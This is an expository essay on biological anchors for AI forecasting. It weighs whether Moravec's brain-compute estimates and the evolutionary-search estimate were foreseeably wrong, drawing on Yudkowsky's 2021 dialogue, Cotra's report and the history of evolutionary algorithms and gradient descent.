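# Was the Cost of Evolving Artificial Intelligence Predictable in Advance? Moravec's Forecasts, the Evolutionary Estimate and the Problem of Hindsight

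## The dispute and the three quantities it turns on

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that forecasters use to estimate how much computation human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will need. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence that anyone can inspect, so people trying to predict when AI would arrive have been trying to measure it since the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and expected human-level machines once computers that fast became affordable. Others reasoned that evolution first had to produce the brain, so they added up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived along the way. Their totals were so large that human-level AI looked very distant.

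Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) attacked both methods in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published on 1 December. Yudkowsky, who had argued publicly about the arrival of AI since the 1990s, wrote it as a dialogue in which a character with his own name debates an imaginary Moravec, an anonymous "Somebody on the Internet" who has calculated evolution's total, and "OpenPhil". "OpenPhil" stands for Open Philanthropy, a foundation (now Coefficient Giving) where the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a long forecast based on biological anchors in 2020. Yudkowsky made up nearly all of the lines, so the dialogue is not evidence of what the real people thought.

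Yudkowsky's character asks OpenPhil to admit that the evolutionary figure was "predictably, a directional overestimate", meaning that a well-informed person at the time should have expected the true number to be lower, even without knowing how much lower. OpenPhil grants that the figure was too high, because AI developers now use gradient descent, which takes less computation, but asks whether anyone could have known this in advance. Yudkowsky's character answers that he rejected the number as absurd when he first saw it, around 2006, with no idea that gradient descent would prevail. OpenPhil then argues that Moravec's figure was a foreseeable and vast underestimate, because he counted the computation a brain uses while it works and ignored the computation needed to train one. OpenPhil adds that people who missed such an obvious gap may have been "motivatedly credulous", ready to accept a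 weak argument because they wanted its conclusion. Yudkowsky's character replies that the gap looks obvious only to people who have never known any AI technique except deep learning.

The argument was still going in 2026. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends much of Cotra's method and attributes her late date mainly to a bad estimate of one parameter, the speed of algorithmic progress. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky was right about the method from the start.

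Whether the estimate was too high or too low depends on which quantity it is compared with. Moravec's figure and the evolutionary figure differ in size, but they are also estimates of different quantities, and the computation needed to train a single mind is a third.

### A rate and two totals

Researchers measure computation by counting elementary arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, though older texts use "operations" or "ops". FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures the speed of computation rather than the total amount. The numbers are so large that forecasters work in powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude.

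The computing power needed to match a brain is a rate, measured in operations per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the mid-1980s he extrapolated from the retina to the whole brain and got 10^13 operations per second, which he later raised to 10^14. Newer estimates overlap with his. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. In his shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". A fast enough computer could do a brain's work once somebody had the program, but the rate doesn't indicate how much it would take to get the program.

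Training cost is all the computation that goes into producing a mind before it starts work. One guess at it is the lifetime anchor, the computation that a human brain performs as a person grows up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is "transformative AI", a system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution), allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. That comes to 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^22 FLOP at Moravec's 10^13 FLOP/s. Cotra doubted that a machine could learn with as little computation as a child, and centred her version of this anchor a thousand times higher than 10^24. One of her reasons was that existing systems already used far more experience than any person. She estimated that the language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text at human reading speed, and AlphaStar,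 which plays the video game StarCraft, on ten thousand lifetimes of play.

The evolutionary-search cost is also a total, but it covers every animal that evolution produced, including those that left no descendants. Cotra estimates it at 10^41 FLOP by multiplying the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at an average moment. Yudkowsky gives 10^43 as the figure he encountered around 2006, but says he has forgotten the exact exponent. On Cotra's numbers, evolution's total exceeds one lifetime's by seventeen orders of magnitude, of which seven come from the longer time and ten from counting all living animals instead of one person.

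Moravec's 10^13 is a rate in operations per second, while the evolutionary estimate of 10^41 is a total number of operations, so it is meaningless to say that his estimate was 28 orders of magnitude lower. Stated per year, the same rate would be about 3 × 10^20, and the apparent gap would shrink by more than seven orders of magnitude. Converting a rate into a total requires choosing a duration. At 10^13 operations per second, a day yields nearly 10^18 operations and 32 years yield 10^22. Reaching 10^41 would take 10^28 seconds, or some twenty billion times the present age of the universe. Counting 18 years instead of 32 lowers the lifetime total by less than half, so the answer depends mainly on whether one counts a single childhood or the history of animal life.

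Moravec compared a brain's speed with a computer's speed, which are the same kind of quantity, and his estimate of the speed needed to run a mind is still at the edge of Carlsmith's range. The charge against him therefore has to be that a computer just fast enough to run a mind is too slow to train one in a reasonable time. If training takes only as much computation as a childhood, 10^22 operations at Moravec's rate, a machine of exactly brain speed would need 32 years, and finishing in four months would take a machine a hundred times faster. If training takes a thousand times as much computation as a childhood, as Cotra guessed, finishing in four months would take 10^18 operations per second, a hundred thousand times Moravec's figure. So the size of his supposed error depends on a training total that his method did not provide.

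Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years. He also points to a Japanese supercomputer that could already do 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure, although nobody had a human-level program to run on it.

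Yudkowsky's criticism of the evolutionary estimate similarly concerns its use as a forecast, not the zoology behind it. The total could be about right for the computation that took place in animal brains and still be far too high as a guess at how much computation engineers would need.

### Two ways to search

Whether engineers could produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used depends on how they search for a good design. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, the evolutionary anchor treats evolution as "a really big search algorithm". Gradient descent is also a search, and a toy example with two parameters (adjustable numbers inside a program) is enough to show how it differs from evolution.

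Call the parameters *a* and *b*, and suppose that the program's error on some task is

(*a* − 3)² + (*b* − 1)².

The error is zero at *a* = 3, *b* = 1, though the searcher does not know this. The search begins at *a* = 0, *b* = 0, where the error is 10.

An evolutionary algorithm varies the parameters at random, scores the variants and keeps the better ones. Say it produces four:

| *a* | *b* | Error |
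|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 8.2 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 13.7 |

It keeps only the third and starts again from there. After four scorings, the error has fallen from 10 to 8.1.

Gradient descent calculates how the error changes with each parameter. At the starting point the slope is −6 for *a* and −2 for *b*, so raising either one lowers the error, and raising *a* lowers it three times as fast. Moving each parameter by a tenth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the error, gives *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, with an error of 6.4. Ten such steps reduce the error to about 0.1.

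Either method works with two parameters. With a million, typically only about a thousandth of a random change's length lies along the direction of steepest improvement. Computing all million slopes takes only a few times as much computation as scoring the program once. An evolutionary search can make up some of the loss by pooling the results of many variants, but it has to score each one in full.

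Gradient descent works only if the error changes smoothly as the parameters change and someone can trace its slope back through the whole program. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score. Natural selection worked with a score too, which was whether an animal left descendants, and each score took a whole life to produce. Because the method requires so little, it appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind.

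### Direction, size and method

"Foreseeably wrong" can mean that a critic could have known in advance the direction of a forecast's error, its size, or the method that would replace the one the forecaster assumed. Evidence that a critic could have known one of these is not evidence that they could have known the others.

Predicting the direction requires the least knowledge. Someone who had seen only the random search above could notice that three in four scorings are wasted and suspect that a more efficient procedure exists. Cotra lists similar savings that don't require gradients. The size of a wild population depends on what its habitat can support, not on what an efficient search needs, and luck so often decides which animals breed that a designed test could select for ability far more reliably. Yudkowsky argues more generally that "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one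 way", so the most efficient known way to produce a mind should require less computation over time.

A forecaster who expects an estimate to prove too high should already have lowered it. The charge therefore counts against anyone who offers 10^41 or 10^43 as a best guess, but much less against someone who offers the figure as a soft upper bound, which the real requirement will probably stay below. Cotra treated her evolutionary anchor more like an upper bound, since she put only about a 10 percent chance on the real requirement exceeding it.

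The size of the reduction is harder to predict, and forecast dates depend on it. The observer of the random search cannot tell whether a better procedure would reduce the computation by a factor of three or ten billion. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky credits gradient descent with a reduction of ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary total, but he wrote that in 2021, after seeing what the method could do, and he does not claim to have had any such number in 2006. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, as Epoch AI reports that Cotra assumed, falling prices alone would take more than eighty years to make up for the lack of such a reduction. Someone who knew only that the evolutionary figure was too high could therefore have said almost nothing about when AI would arrive.

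Yudkowsky does not claim that he could have named the method that would replace evolution, which is a further kind of knowledge. He says only a handful of neural-network researchers could have identified gradient descent a few years early. He calls their knowledge a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel, meaning a truth that a few people hold before the evidence is strong enough to convince everyone else. Even those researchers might have had no idea how much computation the method would save.

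For any of these, "predictable in advance" has to mean that a reason was available at the time, such as a published result, a calculation someone could have done, or an argument from facts that specialists already knew. A later result can show that an estimate was wrong without showing that anyone should have known. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it has happened, makes the two easy to confuse, and memory does little to prevent this. Yudkowsky reports that he dismissed the evolutionary figure on sight, but he wrote this from memory some fifteen years later, in a dialogue where he also wrote the other side. His reason for dismissing it is more useful to examine, because anyone can judge whether it was sound given what people knew in 2006.

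The reason also has to be selective, because an argument that lowers every estimate will be right about the evolutionary figure whether or not it contains any insight into evolution. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, OpenPhil objects that someone using the same argument in 1988 would have told Moravec that 10^13 was too high, since engineers would surely improve on biology. Yudkowsky's own character admits that the point has some weight. The charge against Moravec has to meet the same standard. The enormous training runs that large models turned out to need count against him only if someone in 1988 had grounds to expect them.

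## What was known about evolution as a search method before 2010

The idea of producing a mind by something like evolution is about as old as AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that researchers write a simpler "child machine" and educate it, rather than try to write a program that imitates an adult. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing noted that this process resembles evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

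Turing hoped the process would be "more expeditious than evolution" for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed the measurement up. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". Turing expected to shorten the search for a good design, but he assumed that educating each machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

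Both reasons support the view that evolution's total is an overestimate, and both had been in print for more than half a century when Yudkowsky first saw such a total. They are fairly weak, though. Turing called the speed-up a hope, attached no number to it, and admitted at the start of the discussion that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His second reason depends on a person understanding why a particular machine fails. Gradient descent roughly automates the job of tracing a cause, but Turing described no such calculation. In the same pages, he recommended random search over systematic search for problems with many acceptable solutions.

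### Friedberg's random programs

The first well-known attempt to make a computer program itself by random change went badly. Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student, ran it at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported in January 1958 that he had used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) described the procedure. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions, the machine ran it, and the teacher recorded success or failure. Each success made that program's instructions more likely to appear again in the same positions. A typical task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and put the answer in a given place.

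*Some experiments in machine learning*, a conference paper from March 1959, put the number of errors before the first success at several hundred thousand. It argued that a task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time, which is more than a century. If one random program in 300,000 does the first half and one in 300,000 does the second, then only one in 90 billion does both. A teacher who gave credit for partial success, by recognising a correct first half and saving it before starting on the second, would need only about 600,000 trials altogether.

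By Minsky's account, Friedberg's machine was also about a thousand times slower than writing a fresh random program every time. He blamed what he called the mesa phenomenon and the problem of credit assignment. Changing one instruction in a program usually makes no difference or a very large one, so the scores form flat tablelands with cliffs between them, and a search that takes small steps has nothing to guide its direction. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of the many choices behind a success deserve the credit. A program works because groups of instructions fit together, and rewarding instructions one at a time misses this.

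In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the method. They concluded that grading individual instructions could help, and that dividing a problem into parts and taking them in order of difficulty also helped. Minsky agreed about dividing problems but not about grading instructions. He thought their changes had only made the search more random, which improved its performance to slightly worse than chance, and he observed that the successful division into parts used no reward mechanism. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the man who discovered that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

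These experiments are weaker evidence about natural selection than their numbers suggest, because Friedberg's teacher gave no credit for a partly correct program, while an animal with slightly better eyesight may leave slightly more offspring. When each small change brings some advantage, selection can be quick. The biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated in 1994 that a flat patch of light-sensitive skin could become an eye with a lens in under 400,000 generations, even on pessimistic assumptions. Minsky also allowed for this difference. He held that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems unless it is given advanced resources at the outset or relies on "the fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution". He added that even evolution must have acquired specialised machinery early on, such as the exchange of genetic material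 between chromosomes, which keeps useful groups of genes together. A reader of the leading survey of AI in 1961 would therefore have found both the view that evolution's search was extravagantly large and a reason to think it less wasteful than random change.

### The case for imitating evolution

Other researchers took evolution as a model because it had worked. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described one version in *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966). They evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. These are simple devices that read a symbol, output another and move between a small number of internal states. A mutation might add a state, delete one or redirect a transition, and the program kept a mutant that predicted the past symbols better than its parent did.

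Later runs, described in Fogel and Fogel (1986), *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, a report for the US Army, give an idea of how much computation the method needed. One task was to predict a repeating pattern of twelve zeros and ones. In one run the program found a perfect predictor with eight states at the 63rd prediction, and it evaluated 12,603 offspring over 196 predictions. Thirty earlier runs had produced no perfect predictor. After a change to the mutation rates, five runs out of ten did, with an average of about 3,200 offspring each. The last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, which repeat every 60 terms, were harder to predict. After 3,020 predictions the program had been right 42 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The Fogels also noticed that the proportion of helpful mutations fell as the machines improved, which slowed evolution.

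A programmer who suspected a repeating pattern could have found its length in about two hundred comparisons by checking the sequence against shifted copies of itself. That method requires knowing what to look for. Fogel and Fogel recommended evolution because the standard techniques required an in-depth understanding of the process to be predicted, which often nobody had.

John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) made a stronger claim for efficiency. His genetic algorithms keep a population of strings, score each one, and breed the better ones by crossover, in which two parents each contribute part of the offspring. Holland pointed out that any string is an example of many patterns. The string 1101, for instance, fits the pattern "starts with 1", the pattern "ends in 01", and fourteen others. Each score is therefore evidence about many patterns, and crossover can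 combine good patterns from different parents. If he was right, a genetic algorithm gets far more information from its trials than their number would indicate.

Holland helped to test this, with disappointing results. In the early 1990s he, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest designed a problem to favour crossover. The target was a string of 64 ones in eight blocks of eight, and the score rose with each completed block. Their genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average. A program that flipped one random bit at a time and kept any change that didn't lower the score needed about 6,200. This showed that crossover could fail to reduce the number of evaluations even where Holland expected it to, though one toy problem doesn't settle how useful sexual reproduction is in nature. Few people outside the specialty followed this work at first. Holland's book sold about 2,500 copies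 before its reissue in 1992.

### What one evaluation buys

Calculus gives the most precise reason to think that evolution takes a lot of computation. In 1961 Minsky considered a machine with many adjustable inputs and a score to maximise, where the searcher has no formula for the score and so cannot differentiate it. The searcher can still estimate the slope by changing each input a little and observing how the score changes. Minsky thought it a great virtue of this method that the sampling effort grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The searcher can do far better than linear growth if it has a formula for the score, or a program whose every step it can inspect.

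In his master's thesis of 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student working on rounding errors, described how to find the slope for every parameter in a single backward pass. The method is now known as reverse-mode differentiation. For the two-parameter error from the previous section, (*a* − 3)² + (*b* − 1)², at *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, the computer first works forwards. It finds that the differences are −3 and −1, the squares are 9 and 1, and the error is 10. It then works backwards from the error. Raising either square by a small amount raises the error by the same amount. The square of a difference changes at a rate of twice the difference, so the slopes for the two differences are −6 and −2. The slopes for *a* and *b* are the same, because raising either parameter raises its difference by the same amount. Each forward step has one matching backward step.

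The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of steps in the program and is not multiplied by the number of parameters. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a general result of this kind in 1983, and Andreas Griewank later showed that a full gradient takes at most about five times as much computation as evaluating the function. For an ordinary neural network, it takes closer to three times as much. The computer must either store the intermediate results, which can take a lot of memory, or compute them again. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous among neural-network researchers in 1986 under the name backpropagation.

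Now let *d* be the number of parameters and set it at 1,000,000. A mutation changes the parameters by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and its score gives one number:

change in error ≈ *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *g*_dδ_d

where *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the slopes. A single sum cannot tell the searcher what a million separate slopes are.

| Procedure | Cost, in evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score one mutation | 1 | One combined number |
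| Score the original, then change each parameter in turn | 1,000,001 | All million slopes, approximately |
| Reverse-mode differentiation | 3 to 5 | All million slopes, exact up to rounding |

If one evaluation takes a millisecond, changing every parameter in turn takes about 17 minutes. Reverse-mode differentiation takes three to five milliseconds, which is 200,000 to 330,000 times faster.

An evolutionary algorithm only has to find improvements, not measure every slope, so it is fairer to compare how much each method reduces the error. Suppose the error is shaped like a round bowl. Along any straight line, the largest possible reduction is the square of the slope divided by twice the curvature. In a random direction the slope is typically only a thousandth of the steepest (the fraction shrinks with the square root of *d*), so the largest possible reduction is a millionth as large. Even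 if every mutation had the ideal size and sign, it would take about a million of them to match one good gradient step, which is about the same ratio as before.

The ratio shrinks when the bowl is not round. The number of ideal random steps that match one gradient step is roughly the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. This equals *d* if all the curvatures are the same. If the error curves equally in a thousand directions and is flat in all the others, it is only a thousand, and the advantage is a factor of 200 to 330 after allowing for the extra computation a gradient takes. Someone who did not know the shape of the error for a mind-like program therefore could not have worked out the saving from its number of parameters. Researchers began to measure the gap on large networks only around 2017.

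Evolution could outperform gradient-based training on small networks. David Montana and Lawrence Davis reported in 1989 that a genetic algorithm trained a sonar classifier better than backpropagation did. Their network had only 126 adjustable weights, which limited the theoretical advantage of gradients to a factor of about 40 at most. A population spread over many starting points is also less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. *The Genesys System*, an account of artificial-life experiments from about 1991, cited their work and listed several advantages of evolving networks. The procedure needs only a score, it works unchanged on networks with feedback loops, and many computers can score candidates at the same time. Running trials in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total number of operations.

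The ratio is also hard to apply to biology. Natural selection acted on genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain, while development and learning determine most of the settings of individual connections. The appropriate *d* for evolution is therefore some measure of the genome, which is far smaller than the number of connections in a brain. Dividing the evolutionary total of 10^41 FLOP by the ratio for a large network would confuse a search over genomes with a search over connection settings.

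### Information gained per generation

Turing had noticed another limit. If a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, he wrote, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and being hit for each wrong guess. English carries about one bit of information per letter, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the poem's forty lines would take roughly a thousand answers. Allen Newell, whom Minsky quotes with approval, had a similar worry that the result of a whole chess game seemed to contain too little information for a program to learn from in any reasonable time.

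Biologists and physicists later applied the argument to natural selection. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, whether a given child survives is a yes-or-no outcome that provides at most one bit. Robert Worden used this reasoning in 1995 to derive a "speed limit for evolution". He concluded that the genetic information expressed in a species can typically grow by no more than a few bits per generation, and the part that affects the brain by only a fraction of a bit. He inferred that the design of the human brain differs from that of the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic information, or about an eighth of a bit per generation over roughly 300,000 generations.

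David MacKay reached a much higher figure in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has *G* genes, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of each generation survives. If offspring differ from their parents only through mutation, the species gains about one bit per generation. If parents also shuffle their genes through sexual reproduction, the gain can be on the order of the square root of *G*, or about 10,000 bits for a hundred million genetic sites. Each individual in a large population survives or dies separately, and shuffling lets one round of deaths remove harmful variants at many sites together. MacKay's higher rate depends on every gene contributing independently to fitness. Genes that work only in combination, like Friedberg's instructions, would lower it.

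Worden's estimate of a few bits and MacKay's of ten thousand differ by more than three orders of magnitude, so a forecaster could not have taken a firm number from this literature. Both results still raise doubts about using the computation in animal brains to measure the size of the search. A brain computes throughout an animal's life to find food and avoid predators, but selection responds only to how many descendants the animal leaves. Most of that computation helps the animal but does little to determine which genes spread.

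Yet a low rate of information gain doesn't imply that a better search would need little computation. Worden thought that the genetic design of the brain might take about 100 kilobytes. There are 2^800,000 files of that length, and knowing the length of the right one does not help find it. The information limit also applies to gradients. A million slopes computed from one training example contain no more information about the world than the example does, but they are useful because they show how to adjust every parameter in response to it.

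### Evolvability as a restricted kind of learning

In "Evolvability", which appeared at a conference in 2007 and in a journal in 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked more generally which behaviours evolution could produce with realistic resources. His model assumes an ideal response to every situation an organism might meet. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants and scores them by how well their responses agree with the ideal over a limited number of situations. It passes on a mutant that improves the score, or a neutral one if none does. A class of behaviours is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal with a population size and number of generations that grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

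Valiant showed that anything evolvable in this sense is also learnable, but that some learnable things are not evolvable. In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is equivalent to learnability by correlational statistical queries. A learner limited to these queries can propose a rule and find out approximately how well it agrees with the truth on average, but it cannot look at individual examples.

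A hidden-parity problem shows how much harder this restriction can make a search. An unknown subset of 100 switches controls a light, which comes on if an odd number of the switches in that subset are up. Over random settings of the switches, any wrong guess about the subset agrees with the light exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one switch. All wrong guesses therefore have the same score, as on one of Minsky's mesas, and there are about 10^30 possible subsets. A learner that can examine individual examples can write each as an equation and solve for the subset with slightly more than 100 examples and around a million elementary operations.

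This is the most rigorous evidence from the period that evolution can require vastly more computation than another way of learning, but it bears only indirectly on the dispute over AI. Hidden parities also defeat gradient descent that averages over many examples, because it too works from approximate averages. Valiant's definition treats computation as feasible if it grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. It therefore ignores a factor of *d*, even when that factor makes a millionfold difference between mutation and gradients. Valiant and Feldman also published too late to have influenced anyone who dismissed an evolutionary estimate in 2006.

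### Cheap gradients and the problem of training a mind

None of these results proved that a search requiring less computation would produce a mind. By 1986 backpropagation had made gradients quick to compute, but until about 2006 researchers mostly got poor results when training networks with many layers, partly because the gradients often shrank almost to zero as they passed back through the layers. A forecaster who looked at those networks could reasonably have thought that backpropagation was efficient only at finding mediocre solutions.

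Gradient descent also needs a computable error whose slope gives a useful direction for adjusting the network. For reading handwritten digits, the difference between the network's answer and the correct label worked. In 2006, there was no accepted equivalent for general intelligence, so a researcher could compute slopes efficiently and still not know which error to use. Natural selection remained the only search known to have produced human intelligence.

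## What Moravec forecast, 1976 to 2004

Hans Moravec concluded that if natural selection had produced minds by blind trial and error, engineers could produce them too, once they had fast enough computers. For about thirty years he published estimates of the speed required, first as a graduate student at Stanford University and later at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in that time, and he changed his forecast dates more than once, so people who quote different texts attribute different forecasts to him.

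### A millionfold shortage

In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs to judge depth from pairs of pictures, and his laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow to run them in real time. Few of his colleagues thought speed was the problem. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were adequate and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs.

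Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated the shortage of computing power in two ways. One began with the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he judged the visual cortex thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each image in succession. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it would take 1.6 million PDP-10s to keep up. He then reduced this figure by a factor of ten, because a computer would not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

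For his other estimate, Moravec counted how often the brain's parts change state, without considering what the brain does. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off once a millisecond, they generate up to 4 × 10^13 bits per second, while a PDP-10 could generate at most 10^7. He called the ratio about a million. Since a PDP-10 executed roughly a million instructions per second, a million of them would execute 10^12 instructions per second, the figure he later gave for his estimates from this period.

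Moravec expected the gap between computers and human equivalence to close within ten years. A microcomputer almost as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in 1976, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He predicted that prices would fall a hundredfold in five years, as mass production began, and tenfold in the next five. That would bring the price of human equivalence down to a million dollars by 1986.

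In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas then current in AI were sure to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. Both points concern programs, which neither of Moravec's estimates covered.

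### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec redid the calculation in the 1980s using the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and robot vision programs already did some of the same work. He could therefore estimate how much computation it takes to get the same result without knowing how much each cell does.

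Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained the method most fully. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million fibres leave it. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. Matching the retina therefore takes

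1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. If brain tissue computes as much per unit of volume as the retina does, the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second.

The factor of 100,000 is a generous rounding. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of retina would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only 30,000 times as large. In a later version, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he compared the weight of the brain with the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina and got 75,000. Using either ratio would change the result by less than a factor of ten.

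The choice between volume and neuron count matters more, and it accounts for the difference between his figures of 1988 and 1998. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) put the whole brain at 10^13 operations per second, and he repeated the figures behind that estimate in a 1991 essay, *The Universal Robot*. His estimate for the retina was a billion operations per second in both 1988 and 1998, but the multiplier rose from 10,000 to 100,000. In 2004 he said that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His numbers don't quite fit that account, because a multiplier of 10,000 implies a trillion neurons in the brain, whereas in 1998 he gave the number as 100 billion, which would have produced an estimate of only 10^12.

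Readers could also mistake the units. In *Building a brain, revisited*, a message to an internet discussion group, Nagle (1990) cited *Mind Children* for a figure of 10^14 bits per second. He assumed that one floating-point operation yields 64 bits, which makes this about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The 1998 estimate also uses the figure 10^14, but by coincidence, and there it counts instructions.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He didn't claim that this was enough to simulate a brain cell by cell. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and a neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. The estimate therefore depends on programs that nobody had written for any part of the brain beyond the early stages of vision.

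The journal that published the 1998 paper also published a discussion of it, *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, which the economist Hanson (1998) opened. Another participant, Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina was a fair sample, because it is flat and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, and put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but those ratios make it ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg then tried a different method, supposing that the cortex has 10^8 groups of neurons with 10^14 links between them, each carrying 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10^16 instructions per second.

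Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might be unrepresentative because it has to be thin and transparent. That constraint could have made its circuits unusually dense, or it could have ruled out the best designs. When another commentator asked about possible computation inside neurons, he answered that his method already covered it because it started from what the whole retina accomplishes.

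Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess computation was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction. If the brain's capacity were equivalent to 10^13 instructions per second, the fraction would be a third, and nothing known about Kasparov ruled that out.

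### The disputed date

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary Moravec of 1988 projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Several readers objected that the real Moravec had made no such forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted a sentence from *Mind Children* that appears to be the source of the date. In it, Moravec says that if computers keep improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer will perform the necessary ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer will match it by 2030. Christiano took him to be forecasting major effects from AI between those dates, with wide error bars. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that Moravec saw the hardware as a prerequisite for beginning the research.

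Other readers pointed to page 68 of the book, where Moravec wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028. One who had looked through the book thought this meant a personal computer with computing power equivalent to a brain, not a finished artificial mind. The same reader found a passage in which robots work alongside people in half a century, reasoning far better than humans, with comparable perception and movement. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec's views in 1988 may have differed from those he expressed in 1998.

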